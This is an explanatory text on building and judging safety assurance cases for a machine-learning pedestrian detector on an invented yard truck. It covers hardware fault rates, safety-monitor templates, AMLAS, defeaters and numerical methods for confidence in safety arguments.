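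The assessment needs a rate and a duration for accelerator faults. A beam test can provide the rate for faults caused by radiation, because physicists know how many neutrons reach the ground naturally. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025), one minute in the beam was equivalent to 1,844 years of natural exposure. If the truck's accelerator gave ten wrong outputs in an hour of that beam, the expected rate in the yard would be about one in 11,000 years of continuous operation.

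Radiation is therefore likely to be a minor cause of hardware faults for a single truck at ground level, although it matters more for a large fleet. The failure rate also depends on the network. Coelho and colleagues found that one vision transformer failed five times as often as a smaller one on the same accelerator. Voltage dips, heat and ageing can also cause faults, which neutron-beam tests do not measure.

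Suppose all causes together corrupt the truck's detector once in 10,000 working hours, and the corruption lasts until the computer reloads the model at the start of the next 10-hour working day. It lasts 5 hours on average, so the detector is corrupted for 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05% of the time. In the worst case, a corrupted detector misses everyone and the monitor raises no alarm.

The lidar's ordinary failure rate of 1% applies here because a corrupted detector misses ordinary people as well as those who are hard to detect. Covering the camera during a test imitates this fault fairly well, though it is poor evidence about hard cases. The fault contributes 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000005, or 0.5 in 100,000. Running a known-answer test every minute would make this contribution negligible if the test caught nearly all such corruption, as the truck's calculation below assumes.

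### The truck's hardware term

In the invented example, the truck's computer hangs once in 1,000 hours, the watchdog misses 1% of hangs, and a missed hang lasts one hour before someone notices. The chance that an unnoticed hang is in progress at a random moment is:

(1 ÷ 1,000 per hour) × 0.01 × 1 hour = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The calculation assumes that a separate motor controller keeps the truck moving along its route while the detector, monitor and lidar rules are frozen. The truck then fails on any demand that occurs, so this probability adds directly to its probability of failure on demand:

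P(harm on a demand) ≈ 0.00001 + 0.00117 × P(lidar fails on a case the others missed)

The hang term uses a tenth of the 1-in-10,000 target, which leaves 0.00009 for the second term. The permitted lidar failure share therefore falls from about 8.5% to 7.7% (0.00009 ÷ 0.00117). To support this stricter limit with 95% confidence, the lidar channel must handle 38 hard cases without a failure, instead of 34.

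The 7.7% limit allows for hangs but not for other shared failures, such as worn brakes. Hangs use half of the 2 in 100,000 that the makers reserved for all shared parts, so if the makers keep the whole reserve, the limit is still 6.8%.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption changed | Hang term | Permitted lidar failure share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 7.7% |
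| The watchdog misses 5% of hangs | 5 in 100,000 | 4.3% |
| A missed hang lasts an eight-hour shift | 8 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| The lidar rules run on a separate processor | 1 in 10 million | 8.5% |

The last row again uses the lidar's 1% failure rate for ordinary people and assumes the two processors share nothing that could stop both.

When the watchdog detects a hang, it should apply the brakes before restarting the computer. If it only restarts the computer, and the truck keeps moving for the minute this takes, the 99% of hangs that it detects add 0.00099 ÷ 60, or about 1.7 in 100,000. That is more than the missed hangs contribute.

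Treating a hang as coming "at a random moment" also assumes that hangs are no more likely when people are about. If the computer tends to hang on hot afternoons, when the yard is busy and people step in front of the truck five times as often as usual, the term rises to 5 in 100,000. The makers can check the assumption by comparing the times of recorded hangs with the yard's traffic.

The makers also need evidence that the watchdog misses no more than 1% of hangs. If they deliberately cause about 300 hangs and it catches every one, they can claim this with 95% confidence. The hangs must resemble those that occur in service. Stopping the detection program 300 times would test only one kind of hang, probably one that is easy to catch, so the makers should also block drivers, exhaust the memory, overheat the chip and disturb the clock.

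## Writing the argument that connects the evidence

The makers of the yard truck now have a calculation with a term for each way the truck can fail. A reviewer who sees only the result cannot tell which figures came from tests, which are estimates, or why it is valid to multiply and add them. The assurance case has to explain this so that someone outside the project can follow and challenge each step.

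### The safety-monitor template

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote the *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. One template covers a sensor that uses machine learning and has a safety monitor around it. Its top claim is that the sensor and monitor together have some required property. For the truck, this could be that the camera system rarely misses a person without flagging the miss. Four claims support it:

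- Sensor: the sensor performs well enough for its role. The evidence comes from its development and from real and simulated trials.
- Guards: the monitor's checks, called guards, detect when the system is about to leave the region in which it is safe.
- Recovery: the system then returns to that region in time. The truck tries to do this by slowing down.
- Side claim: if the other three claims are true, the top claim is true as well.

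The template includes three types of guard. An environment guard checks for unsuitable conditions, such as darkness. A health guard looks for signs that the network is performing poorly. For example, it can slightly alter the most influential parts of the input and count how often the network still gives the same answer. A behaviour guard checks that outputs stay within set limits, although an unstable output can stay within them and go undetected. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards because it might make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify.

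They do not develop the recovery claim further, because conventional engineering can support it. The truck's makers should not skip it, though. Their calculation treats all 28 flagged misses as harmless, so someone has to show that slowing down was enough in each case.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider the template's structure unremarkable. The difficult reasoning is in the side claim, which has to deal with faults common to the sensor and its guards. In one of their examples, two object detectors with different cameras each find 85% of vehicles, and tests indicate that their failures are independent, so both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, roughly what Gottschalk and colleagues measured for separately trained networks, both would miss it about 10% of the time.

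The template fits the truck's camera and monitor but not the whole truck. The template's recovery action starts only when a guard raises an alarm, while the lidar channel brakes without needing one. The makers therefore need a separate claim about the lidar and a side claim to connect it to the rest of the argument.

### What AMLAS adds for the learned component

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method called AMLAS that supplies the detail for the sensor claim. It has six stages, and each produces documents and a piece of the argument:

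1. Scoping: allocate safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis to the component.
2. Requirements: translate them into requirements that engineers can measure on a model.
3. Data: show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep the verification data separate from development.
4. Learning: record the design choices and select a model using internal test data.
5. Verification: test the chosen model on the separate data, and prove properties where possible.
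6. Deployment: check the model on its real hardware, log the assumptions and monitor them in service.

The running example is a car that must obey stop signs. One safety requirement is that the detector correctly locates a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Stage 2 combines this and two other requirements into a single requirement for a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

That translation can let an unsafe detector pass. A detector that makes no false detections but finds the sign in only 90% of frames can have an average precision of 0.90. It would satisfy the stage 2 requirement but violate the safety requirement. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the threshold against the original requirements, and reviewers should read that justification closely because of cases like this.

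AMLAS encourages testers to include more difficult cases in the verification data than the system will normally meet, which helps find faults but distorts the measured failure rate. Suppose the truck's detector misses 1% of people at dusk and 0.1% by day. If half of the verification cases are at dusk, the measured miss rate is 0.55%. If only a tenth of the yard's demands occur at dusk, the true rate is 0.19%. To correct for this, the makers have to reweight the results or collect a second, representative set.

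AMLAS covers only the learned component. Paterson and colleagues refer readers to other guidance, including ISO 21448, for the safety of the whole system. They list the choice of precise safety metrics among the open questions.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, organises evidence by how failures arise. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leaves a weakness in the model. Certain inputs trigger the weakness and produce an error. The error becomes a dangerous failure if nothing downstream compensates for it. Applied to the truck, the four categories look like this:

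| Category | The truck's evidence | Role in the calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured failure rate | 40 misses in 20,000 encounters | Supplies a number |
| Weaknesses of the model | Misses sorted by cause, robustness tests | Shows which conditions need their own numbers |
| Measures during operation | The monitor's 28 timely alarms, lidar tests | Supplies coverage |
| Measures during design | Retraining on noisy and blurred images | Supplies no further number, because the 40 misses already reflect it |

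Sorting the evidence this way guards against counting the retraining twice. Burton also asks for a separate coverage figure for each class of error. Suppose that, of the truck's 40 misses, the monitor flagged 21 of the 30 caused by low sun, 1 of the 4 caused by dark, wet clothing, and all 6 of the others. Its overall coverage would be 70%, but its coverage for people in dark, wet clothing would be only 25%.

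The last step in Burton's scheme is to conclude that the system meets its acceptance criterion because every property meets its target and the operational measures catch the required share of each class of error. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and asks assessors to make it as small as possible, but gives no formula for calculating the overall failure rate from the separate targets.

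### What remains for the assessor

| Source | What it organises | What the assessor must add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | The claims about sensor, guards and recovery | The reasoning and calculation inside the side claim |
| Paterson and colleagues | Evidence about the component, from requirements to deployment | A failure rate under real use, and the effect of monitors and fallback channels |
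| Burton | Evidence by its place in the chain from cause to failure | The formula that joins the separate targets, and the effect of hardware faults |

Dong and colleagues come closer to a calculation, because their assurance-case template uses a fault tree to divide the system's target. The template includes a side claim that the fault-tree study is good enough, but they leave the full argument for that claim out of scope. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) makes a similar point about assurance-case diagrams, whose notation leaves the logic of the claims and the scope of the evidence to the analyst.

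The truck's makers can reasonably use the monitor template for the overall structure, AMLAS for the detector's documents, and Burton's categories to decide where to split the figures, but they have to write the combining step themselves.

### The truck's argument

The argument below uses the invented figures from the truck's calculation, with terms for out-of-scope use and missing labels that follow the equation of Kläs and colleagues. It keeps the full reserve of 2 in 100,000 for shared parts, split equally between computer hangs and everything else.

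- Top claim: in this yard, the truck fails to prevent harm on at most 1 in 10,000 demands.
  - Target
    - Claim: a truck that meets this figure strikes people no more than half as often as human drivers do.
    - Evidence: strike records from human-driven trucks, and a count of 50 demands a year.
    - Assumption: people will not step in front of the truck more often once they trust it.
    - Owner: site safety manager.
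  - Combination
    - Claim: the truck's failure probability is at most 0.00002 + (0.999 × 0.00097 + 0.001 × 0.20) × 0.068, which is just under 0.0001.
    - Justification: the fault tree shows that harm requires either a failed shared part, or a person whom the camera system misses without warning and the lidar channel also fails to protect. The makers count unflagged misses directly and measure the lidar on those same cases, so neither step assumes independence.
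    - Assumption: the lidar does as well on undetected out-of-scope demands as on the hard cases in the tests.
    - Owner: lead safety engineer, with a reviewer from outside the project.
  - Unflagged misses
    - Claim: the detector misses a person and the monitor gives no timely alarm on at most 0.00097 of demands within the design domain.
    - Evidence: 12 such cases in the 20,000 encounters, on the truck's own computer.
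    - Assumptions: the encounters match the yard's demands, the makers fixed the alarm threshold beforehand, and slowing is enough after an alarm.
    - Owner: perception lead.
  - Missing labels
    - Claim: the test records include everyone who crossed, so this term is zero.
    - Evidence: the log of staged crossings, and a freshly relabelled sample of the recordings.
    - Assumption: the sample is typical of the other recordings.
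    - Owner: data manager.
  - Out-of-scope demands
    - Claim: at most 1 demand in 1,000 falls outside the design domain.
    - Evidence: weather records, delivery logs and expert estimates.
    - Assumption: staff park the truck when it snows.
    - Owner: yard manager.
  - Detection of out-of-scope demands
    - Claim: the truck detects at least 80% of them in time, which leaves the 0.20 in the formula.
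    - Evidence: trials of the position check and rain gauge, and expert judgement about what they cannot detect.
    - Assumption: the sensors stay calibrated.
    - Owner: test manager.
  - Lidar channel
    - Claim: it fails to protect at most 6.8% of the people whom the camera system misses without warning.
    - Evidence: 12 successes in 12 hard cases. The claim needs 43 without a failure, so it is still open.
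    - Assumption: recreated cases are as hard as the originals.
    - Owner: lidar engineer.
  - Computer hangs
    - Claim: an unnoticed hang is in progress on at most 1 demand in 100,000.
    - Evidence: the log of hangs, and about 300 deliberately caused hangs, all of which the watchdog must catch.
    - Assumptions: someone notices a missed hang within an hour, and hangs are no more common when the yard is busy.
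    - Owner: hardware engineer.
  - Brakes and other shared parts
    - Claim: they fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000.
    - Evidence: brake tests and maintenance records.
    - Assumption: technicians carry out every scheduled inspection.
    - Owner: maintenance manager.

The list shows that the top claim does not yet hold. With 12 hard cases, the lidar's failure rate could still be as high as 22%, and good evidence elsewhere in the list cannot make up for that. The combination claim also needs a stated confidence that accounts for doubt about all the inputs. Injuries from unnecessary stops need a separate branch of the argument.

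### Stating and answering defeaters

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as the truck striking two people in its first month. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even if the evidence is sound.

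People who build a case for their own system tend to notice what supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore recommends a systematic, documented search for defeaters, including attempts to argue the opposite of the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under this method, a case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

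In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a card that records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team is responding. The card also states the remaining risk and whether the defeater is still open.

One example from Gohar and colleagues is a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument treats the combination as redundancy, but the card lists the risk that badly calibrated sensors could make the combined result worse. The response on the card is to stop the camera from pointing near the sun, which helps with glare but not with calibration or radar clutter. A reviewer can see this gap by comparing two fields of the card. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format on case studies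 but not yet in a user study.

For the truck, "low sun accounts for 5% of the test encounters but 10% of the yard's demands" is a better objection than "the tests may be unrepresentative", which is too vague to answer. Suppose the objection is true, and 9 of the 12 unflagged misses happened in low sun. The rate of unflagged misses is then 9 in 1,000 in low sun and 3 in 19,000 otherwise. Weighted by the yard's conditions, the average is about 0.00104 instead of 0.0006, which is above the 0.00097 in the argument even before any allowance for chance.

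Separate 95% upper bounds for the two conditions give a combined bound of about 0.0019. The share of cases in which the lidar is allowed to fail then drops below 4%, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 80 hard cases instead of 43. The makers can find out whether the defeater is right by logging how often people cross in low sun. If it is, they can use the new figures or keep the truck out of the affected lane at those hours.

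Another defeater is that the makers tuned the monitor's alarm threshold on the test set, in which case the figure of 28 out of 40 is probably too good. More analysis of the same encounters cannot correct this. AMLAS prevents the problem by withholding the verification data until the developers consider the model ready for release. The makers should treat the threshold the same way, which they can do by freezing it now and testing it on new encounters.

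If they cannot collect new encounters, they can withdraw the claim and give the monitor no credit. The detector's upper bound of 0.0026 then replaces 0.00097, and the lidar is allowed to fail on at most about 2.9% of the people the detector misses. Supporting that limit takes just over 100 detector misses with no lidar failure.

The lidar may also share the camera's weakness at detecting people in dark, wet clothing. Such people account for the other 3 of the 12 unflagged misses, and the lidar stopped the truck in all 3. Three successes show only that the lidar's failure rate for such people is below 63%. If the lidar missed half of the people dressed this way, this cause alone would contribute 0.000075, almost all of the 0.00008 that the argument allows for people whom every channel misses.

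This defeater undercuts the lidar claim, because the lidar could succeed in all 43 varied hard cases when only about 11 of them include dark, wet clothing. The makers should recreate at least 29 crossings with such clothing. If the lidar handles all of them, its failure rate there is at most 10%. Multiplying that by the 95% upper bound on how often such unflagged misses occur, about 0.00039, gives a contribution of roughly 0.00004, or half the allowance. The makers could also require everyone in the yard to wear reflective vests, but the argument would then depend on people wearing them.

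### How such arguments go wrong

A list of evidence can include the same evidence twice. The 20,000 encounters gave two upper bounds on the truck's failure probability: 1.5 in 10,000 from the whole truck, with 95% confidence, and 2.1 in 10,000 from the separate parts, with 90% confidence. If the encounters contained too little low sun, both bounds are wrong for the same reason. The bounds are therefore not independent, and it would be a mistake to multiply the 5% and 10% doubts and claim 99.5% confidence in the weaker bound.

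*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common-cause failures and differences in the conditions under which each result is valid. Reusing data is legitimate when the calculation accounts for the reuse, as the union bound does. The makers can show where data is reused by naming each dataset and listing every claim that relies on it.

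Other arguments contain sound claims that don't support any numerical estimate. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under UL 4600 if evidence supports every claim and the evidence rests on objective data. "Competent engineers developed the monitor under a certified process" could meet those criteria, but it does not show whether the monitor's coverage is 70% or 30%. It belongs in the argument as support for the separate claim that the makers have reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, or as a reason to trust the test records.

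A number can also fail to support the claim beside it. Bloomfield and colleagues give a speculative example in which a system is claimed to identify 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. The evidence is that a tracker tracked 41% of pedestrians and lost 19% over 20 frames. The claim apparently counts the remaining 40% as identified, although the tracker's own measure counts them as neither tracked nor lost. For every claim, a reviewer should ask which term it changes or which assumption behind a term it supports.

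Assumptions that nobody checks in operation are harder to spot, because they may be true on the day of the review. The hang claim assumes that someone notices a frozen computer within an hour. If the yard later starts an unstaffed night shift, this assumption is no longer true, and the hang term could rise eightfold without any change to the truck. The hardware engineer who owns the claim may never hear about the new shift.

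Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, found a similar gap in machine-learning practice generally. In the 44 studies they reviewed, tools rarely connected signals from running systems with development records and the people responsible. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes attaching a runtime monitor to each relevant claim, with an identifier that links the monitor's log to that claim. Such a monitor can reveal a broken assumption, but runtime monitoring typically reports only whether the system has violated a constraint, not how the failure probability has changed (*CUBICS*, 2026).

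Some assumptions in the truck's safety argument can be checked without special software. The yard manager can tell the hardware engineer whenever shift patterns change, and a supervisor can count people without vests once a week. Each check needs a rule agreed in advance, such as parking the truck if more than 1 person in 50 is without a vest, so that the supervisor does not have to negotiate with busy yard staff about whether the argument still holds.

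## Judging how much confidence the argument deserves

Even if the yard truck's makers collect the missing lidar evidence, so that every claim in their argument has support, a reviewer may be only 90% sure that the truck fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. A test log could be wrong, or the test encounters could differ from those in the yard in a way nobody has noticed. The 90% measures the reviewer's trust in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares such trust to a weather forecaster's record. If 19 out of 20 forecasts of sunshine have come true, the 95% measures the forecaster's reliability rather than any property of tomorrow's weather.

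A 95% statistical bound accounts only for sampling error, so the reviewer has to place less than 95% confidence in it to allow for the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

### What 90% confidence guarantees

Let y be the claimed limit on the failure probability, and let x be the reviewer's doubt that the claim is true. The highest chance of failure on the next demand that fits this belief comes from assuming the worst in both cases:

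- If the claim is true, which has probability 1 − x, the truck fails as often as the claim allows, with probability y.
- If the claim is false, which has probability x, nothing limits the failure probability, so the truck could fail on every demand.

Adding the two cases gives:

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 10% doubt and the truck's target of 1 in 10,000, this is 0.1 + 0.0001 − 0.00001, or about 0.10. That is 1,000 times the target, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. To guarantee 1 in 10,000 this way, the reviewer would need about 99.995% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 20,000.

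A 10% chance of hitting the next person is implausibly high for a truck that stopped for everyone in 20,000 encounters. The figure is so high because a single statement of confidence does not limit how dangerous the truck could be if the claim is false.

It also applies to only one demand. At 50 demands a year, a truck that always failed would probably strike someone within a week or two. If the owner withdrew the truck after the first strike, the expected number of people struck in the first year would be at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.005, or about 0.10, which is still about 20 times the yearly target of 0.005.

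### Evidence that makes the result less severe

Bloomfield (2024) gives a more general version of the calculation, with an upper limit on the failure probability if the claim turns out to be wrong. Calling that limit m:

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × m

| What the reviewer believes about the truck | Limit on the chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| 90% sure of 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 |
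| 90% sure of 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
| 99% sure of 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 90% sure of 1 in 10,000, and certain of 1 in 100 | 0.0011 |
| 99% sure of 1 in 10,000, and certain of 1 in 100 | 0.0002 |

Claiming a lower failure probability does not help if confidence in the claim stays the same. Reducing doubt about the claim helps, as does limiting the damage if it is wrong.

Reviewers can rarely be certain about m, but a weaker claim held with more confidence also lowers the limit, though by less. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets one safety integrity level and 99% confident that it is better than the level below. If the truck's reviewer is 90% sure of at most 1 in 10,000 and 99% sure of at most 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.010, instead of 0.10.

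Failure-free tests can also rule out the worst possibilities. A truck that failed on 1 encounter in 1,000 would have about a 2 in a billion chance of getting through 20,000 encounters without a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference is a formal way to combine such a record with earlier doubts. But this works only if the reviewer's doubt is not about the tests. If the 10% doubt is that the test encounters do not resemble those in the yard, they cannot show how the truck would perform there, but supervised running in the yard could.

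A doubt may also affect only some demands. If the reviewer's whole 10% doubt is about low sun, and a tenth of demands occur in low sun, m is about 0.1 even if the truck always fails in those conditions. The limit then falls to about 0.010.

### Combining confidence in several claims

The reviewer's confidence in the top claim depends on the claims below it. For example, the top claim holds only if five of the truck's claims are all true: those about unflagged misses, missing labels, the lidar channel, computer hangs and the brakes. The reviewer's confidence in each of the five is 0.98.

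If a reviewer is 98% confident in each of five independent claims, their confidence that all five are true is about 90% (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). Independent here means that finding one claim false would not change the reviewer's confidence in the others.

Adding the doubts does not require the claims to be independent. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the five claims is false is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, so the confidence that all five are true is at least 0.90. It cannot exceed 0.98, because all five claims together cannot be more likely to be true than any one of them.

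An assessor can use a Bayesian network to calculate where between 0.90 and 0.98 the confidence in all five claims lies. The network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each statement. Suppose all five claims rely on one data logger, which has a 1% chance of having recorded false data. If the data are false, all five claims are false, and otherwise the claims are independent. For each claim to keep its overall probability of 0.98, its probability when the logger has recorded correctly must be 0.98 ÷ 0.99. The confidence in all five is then 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99)⁵, or about 0.94. Confirming that the logger recorded correctly would raise it to 0.95.

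The probabilities are hard to get. A statement that depends on five yes-or-no statements needs a table of 32 probabilities, and *Assurance 2.0* considers it seldom credible that anyone can supply full tables for such a network.

Dempster–Shafer belief functions let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. In ordinary probability, any belief withheld from a claim goes to its opposite. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) explains why this can mislead. An analyst with poor tracking data has little reason to believe that two satellites will collide, but a low probability of collision means a high probability of a miss.

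If the reviewer has no evidence that any of the truck's five claims is false, they could assign 0.98 to "true" for each claim and leave 0.02 uncommitted. If the claims are independent, the belief that all five are true is again 0.904. Their plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that at least one is false, is 1. If the reviewer instead assigned 0.01 to "false" and left 0.01 uncommitted for each claim, belief would stay at 0.904 but plausibility would fall to 0.99⁵ = 0.951. The gap between belief and plausibility is the part of the doubt that comes from ignorance. Subjective logic, a related scheme, also separates disbelief from ignorance.

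Some engineers instead count resolved defeaters, using a notation described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). If reviewers have raised ten defeaters against the five claims and the makers have resolved nine, the score is 9|10, read as "nine out of ten". This is not a probability of 0.9, and it is not calculated from the 0.98s. Raising and resolving ten trivial defeaters would improve the score to 19|20, even if the one still unresolved is fatal to the argument.

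### The formula depends on the argument

The calculations so far assume that every claim is necessary, but claims can support a conclusion in other ways. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, therefore choose the formula according to how the claims support the one above them. The same five figures of 0.98 give very different results:

| How the five claims support the one above | Calculation | Confidence |
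| --- | --- | --- |
| All are necessary, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.904 |
| Each is a separate, independent reason to believe it | Multiply the doubts | 0.999999997 |
| They cover separate, equally important parts of the problem | Take the average | 0.98 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 0.98 |

In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods have independent weaknesses, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, the combined confidence falls to about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% that testing alone seemed to provide.

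Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each claim when an argument deals with hazards separately. This looks too generous when the overall claim is that every hazard is under control, because one uncontrolled hazard makes it false. If the confidence is 0.98 for each of five independent hazards, the average is 0.98, but the confidence that all five are under control is 0.90. An average is appropriate when exactly one of the cases will arise, for example when each of five claims covers the next demand in a different kind of weather.

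The truck's top claim depends on all of its supporting claims. The reviewer should therefore add up the doubts about those claims, or multiply the confidences if there is good reason to think the claims are independent.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging assurance cases, gives numbers a secondary role. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts with logical soundness. At each step, the supporting claims must together guarantee the claim above, not just make it likely. For the truck, this requires a side claim that the fault tree includes every route to harm. Some of this checking can be automated. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how to translate claims into logical rules so that software can search them for gaps and contradictions.

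Evidence supports a safety argument in two steps. The evidence must show what was measured, and the measurement must then support a useful claim. Bloomfield and Rushby show how the second step can fail with an example from the Second World War. American bombers needed armour on their engines, even though those that returned had more bullet holes in the fuselage (1.73 per square foot) than in the engines (1.11). The counts left out the bombers that had been hit badly in the engines and had not returned. The truck's test records are similarly incomplete if annotators overlooked the people who were hardest to see.

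The reviewer should also ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. One measure of this, from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, is the logarithm of a ratio:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose the truck's lidar channel fails on either 2% or 20% of the hard cases. The probability of 12 successes in a row is 0.78 at the 2% rate and 0.069 at the 20% rate, a ratio of about 11. For 43 successes in a row, the ratio is about 6,000. Good's measure, the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, rises from about 1.1 to 3.8.

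The probabilistic valuation comes after the logical check because the arithmetic alone can favor a worse argument. If the reviewer multiplies the confidences in the claims, deleting the claim about the truck's brakes would raise the overall confidence from 0.904 to 0.922. The logical check prevents this, because without that claim the argument no longer shows that the truck will stop. Bloomfield and Rushby originally recommended multiplying confidences or adding doubts throughout the argument. They withdrew that advice for general use in a note of August 2025, because neither calculation reflects why the claims support their parent claim.

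The last two parts of the method are defeaters and residual doubts. An open defeater makes the claim it challenges "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on that one, however strong the rest of the case is. The claims may still be true, since a failed argument for the truck's safety does not prove that the truck is dangerous. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby require the makers to deal with defeaters before anyone calculates a number.

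The makers may accept a doubt they cannot remove if its risk is low enough. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts by severity and rule out accepting any that are significant. A single minor doubt is acceptable, and a group of them is manageable if their total risk stays below the acceptable limit. For example, if software analysis leaves warnings for people to check by hand, 10 might be acceptable but not 100. Doubts are negligible if they are harmless even in large numbers.

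### The case against numbers

Graydon and Holloway tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence, most of them based on Bayesian networks or belief functions. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that the methods could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one case, in which a system is argued to be safe because its makers have dealt with every hazard on a list. Changing the confidence that the list is complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, which means being almost certain that it is incomplete, reduced the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

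Other examples show problems with averaging. If 19 claims have a confidence of 0.98 and one has 0.10, the average is 0.94, although the system may depend on the weak claim. Splitting a claim can also change the average. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but dividing the stronger claim into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would reject a claim held with only 0.10 confidence before calculating anything. They also multiply by the confidence in the side claim, so a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete would reduce confidence in safety to 0.009%. They consider the splitting example contrived because each smaller piece of evidence would normally deserve less confidence.

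The reply about the hazard list is convincing, but the reply about weak claims works only when the weakness is obvious. A reviewer might accept a claim held with 0.80 confidence. If the other 19 claims were each held at 0.98, averaging would give 0.97 overall, while multiplying would give 0.54. The logical check and the choice of formula both depend on human judgement.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on real assurance cases to find out what they do. They had invited 29 people from their professional networks, and the 19 they interviewed had on average 16 years of experience in systems assurance. They asked everyone the same open questions about methods, uses and obstacles. Two analysts then independently labelled the topics in each transcript and discussed their disagreements.

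| Finding | People, out of 19 |
| --- | --- |
| Had used independent or peer review | 19 |
| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
| Had used a numerical method on a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative opinion of numerical methods | 13 |
| Had a positive opinion of them | 1 |
| Had used confidence results to support a decision to deploy | 6 |

The critics saw no proof that the methods give trustworthy results, and they doubted that anyone could turn detailed technical knowledge into reliable inputs. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers and regulators may trust it. Others expected trouble defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. The methods also take considerable work. One based on belief functions needs at least three inputs for every element of the argument, or over 1,500 for a case with 500 elements.

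The participants were more positive about defeaters. One organisation that already had safety cases for its product found about 25 new problems when it first searched for defeaters, and about half were hard to fix. But participants did not know when to stop searching, and one thought engineers rely too much on peer review.

The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Of the 13 people with a negative opinion, 11 knew about numerical methods but had never used one on a real system. Two interviewees had done so, of whom one was positive and the other's view was unclear. The study is therefore good evidence that these practitioners distrust the methods, but it provides little evidence about how well the methods work.

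### What the numbers are good for

Words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby note that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. They also give an example of numbers misleading people. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

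They defend numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak points, for which the exact values matter less. In one example, a Bayesian network about software testing with made-up probabilities, an incorrect program had a 33% chance of passing its tests. The weak point was the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is right. Testing only when the specification was clearly testable reduced the chance to 13%. The exercise drew attention to a part of the argument that had originally been assumed to be sound.

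In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case for advanced AI, which argues that the system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One step claims that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within a week. This requires detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days and removing the system within one more day. Bloomfield and Rushby report the estimated confidences as 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives 22%, which is the right calculation here because each estimate assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Adding the doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) gives 115%, so that method guarantees no confidence in the claim.

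The 22% is no more reliable than the three estimates behind it, but the calculation helps to set priorities. Raising confidence in detection to 90% would raise the result to 41%, while raising confidence in the revision to 90% would raise it only to 24%. Detection would remain the best place to start even if each estimate were wrong by several percentage points.

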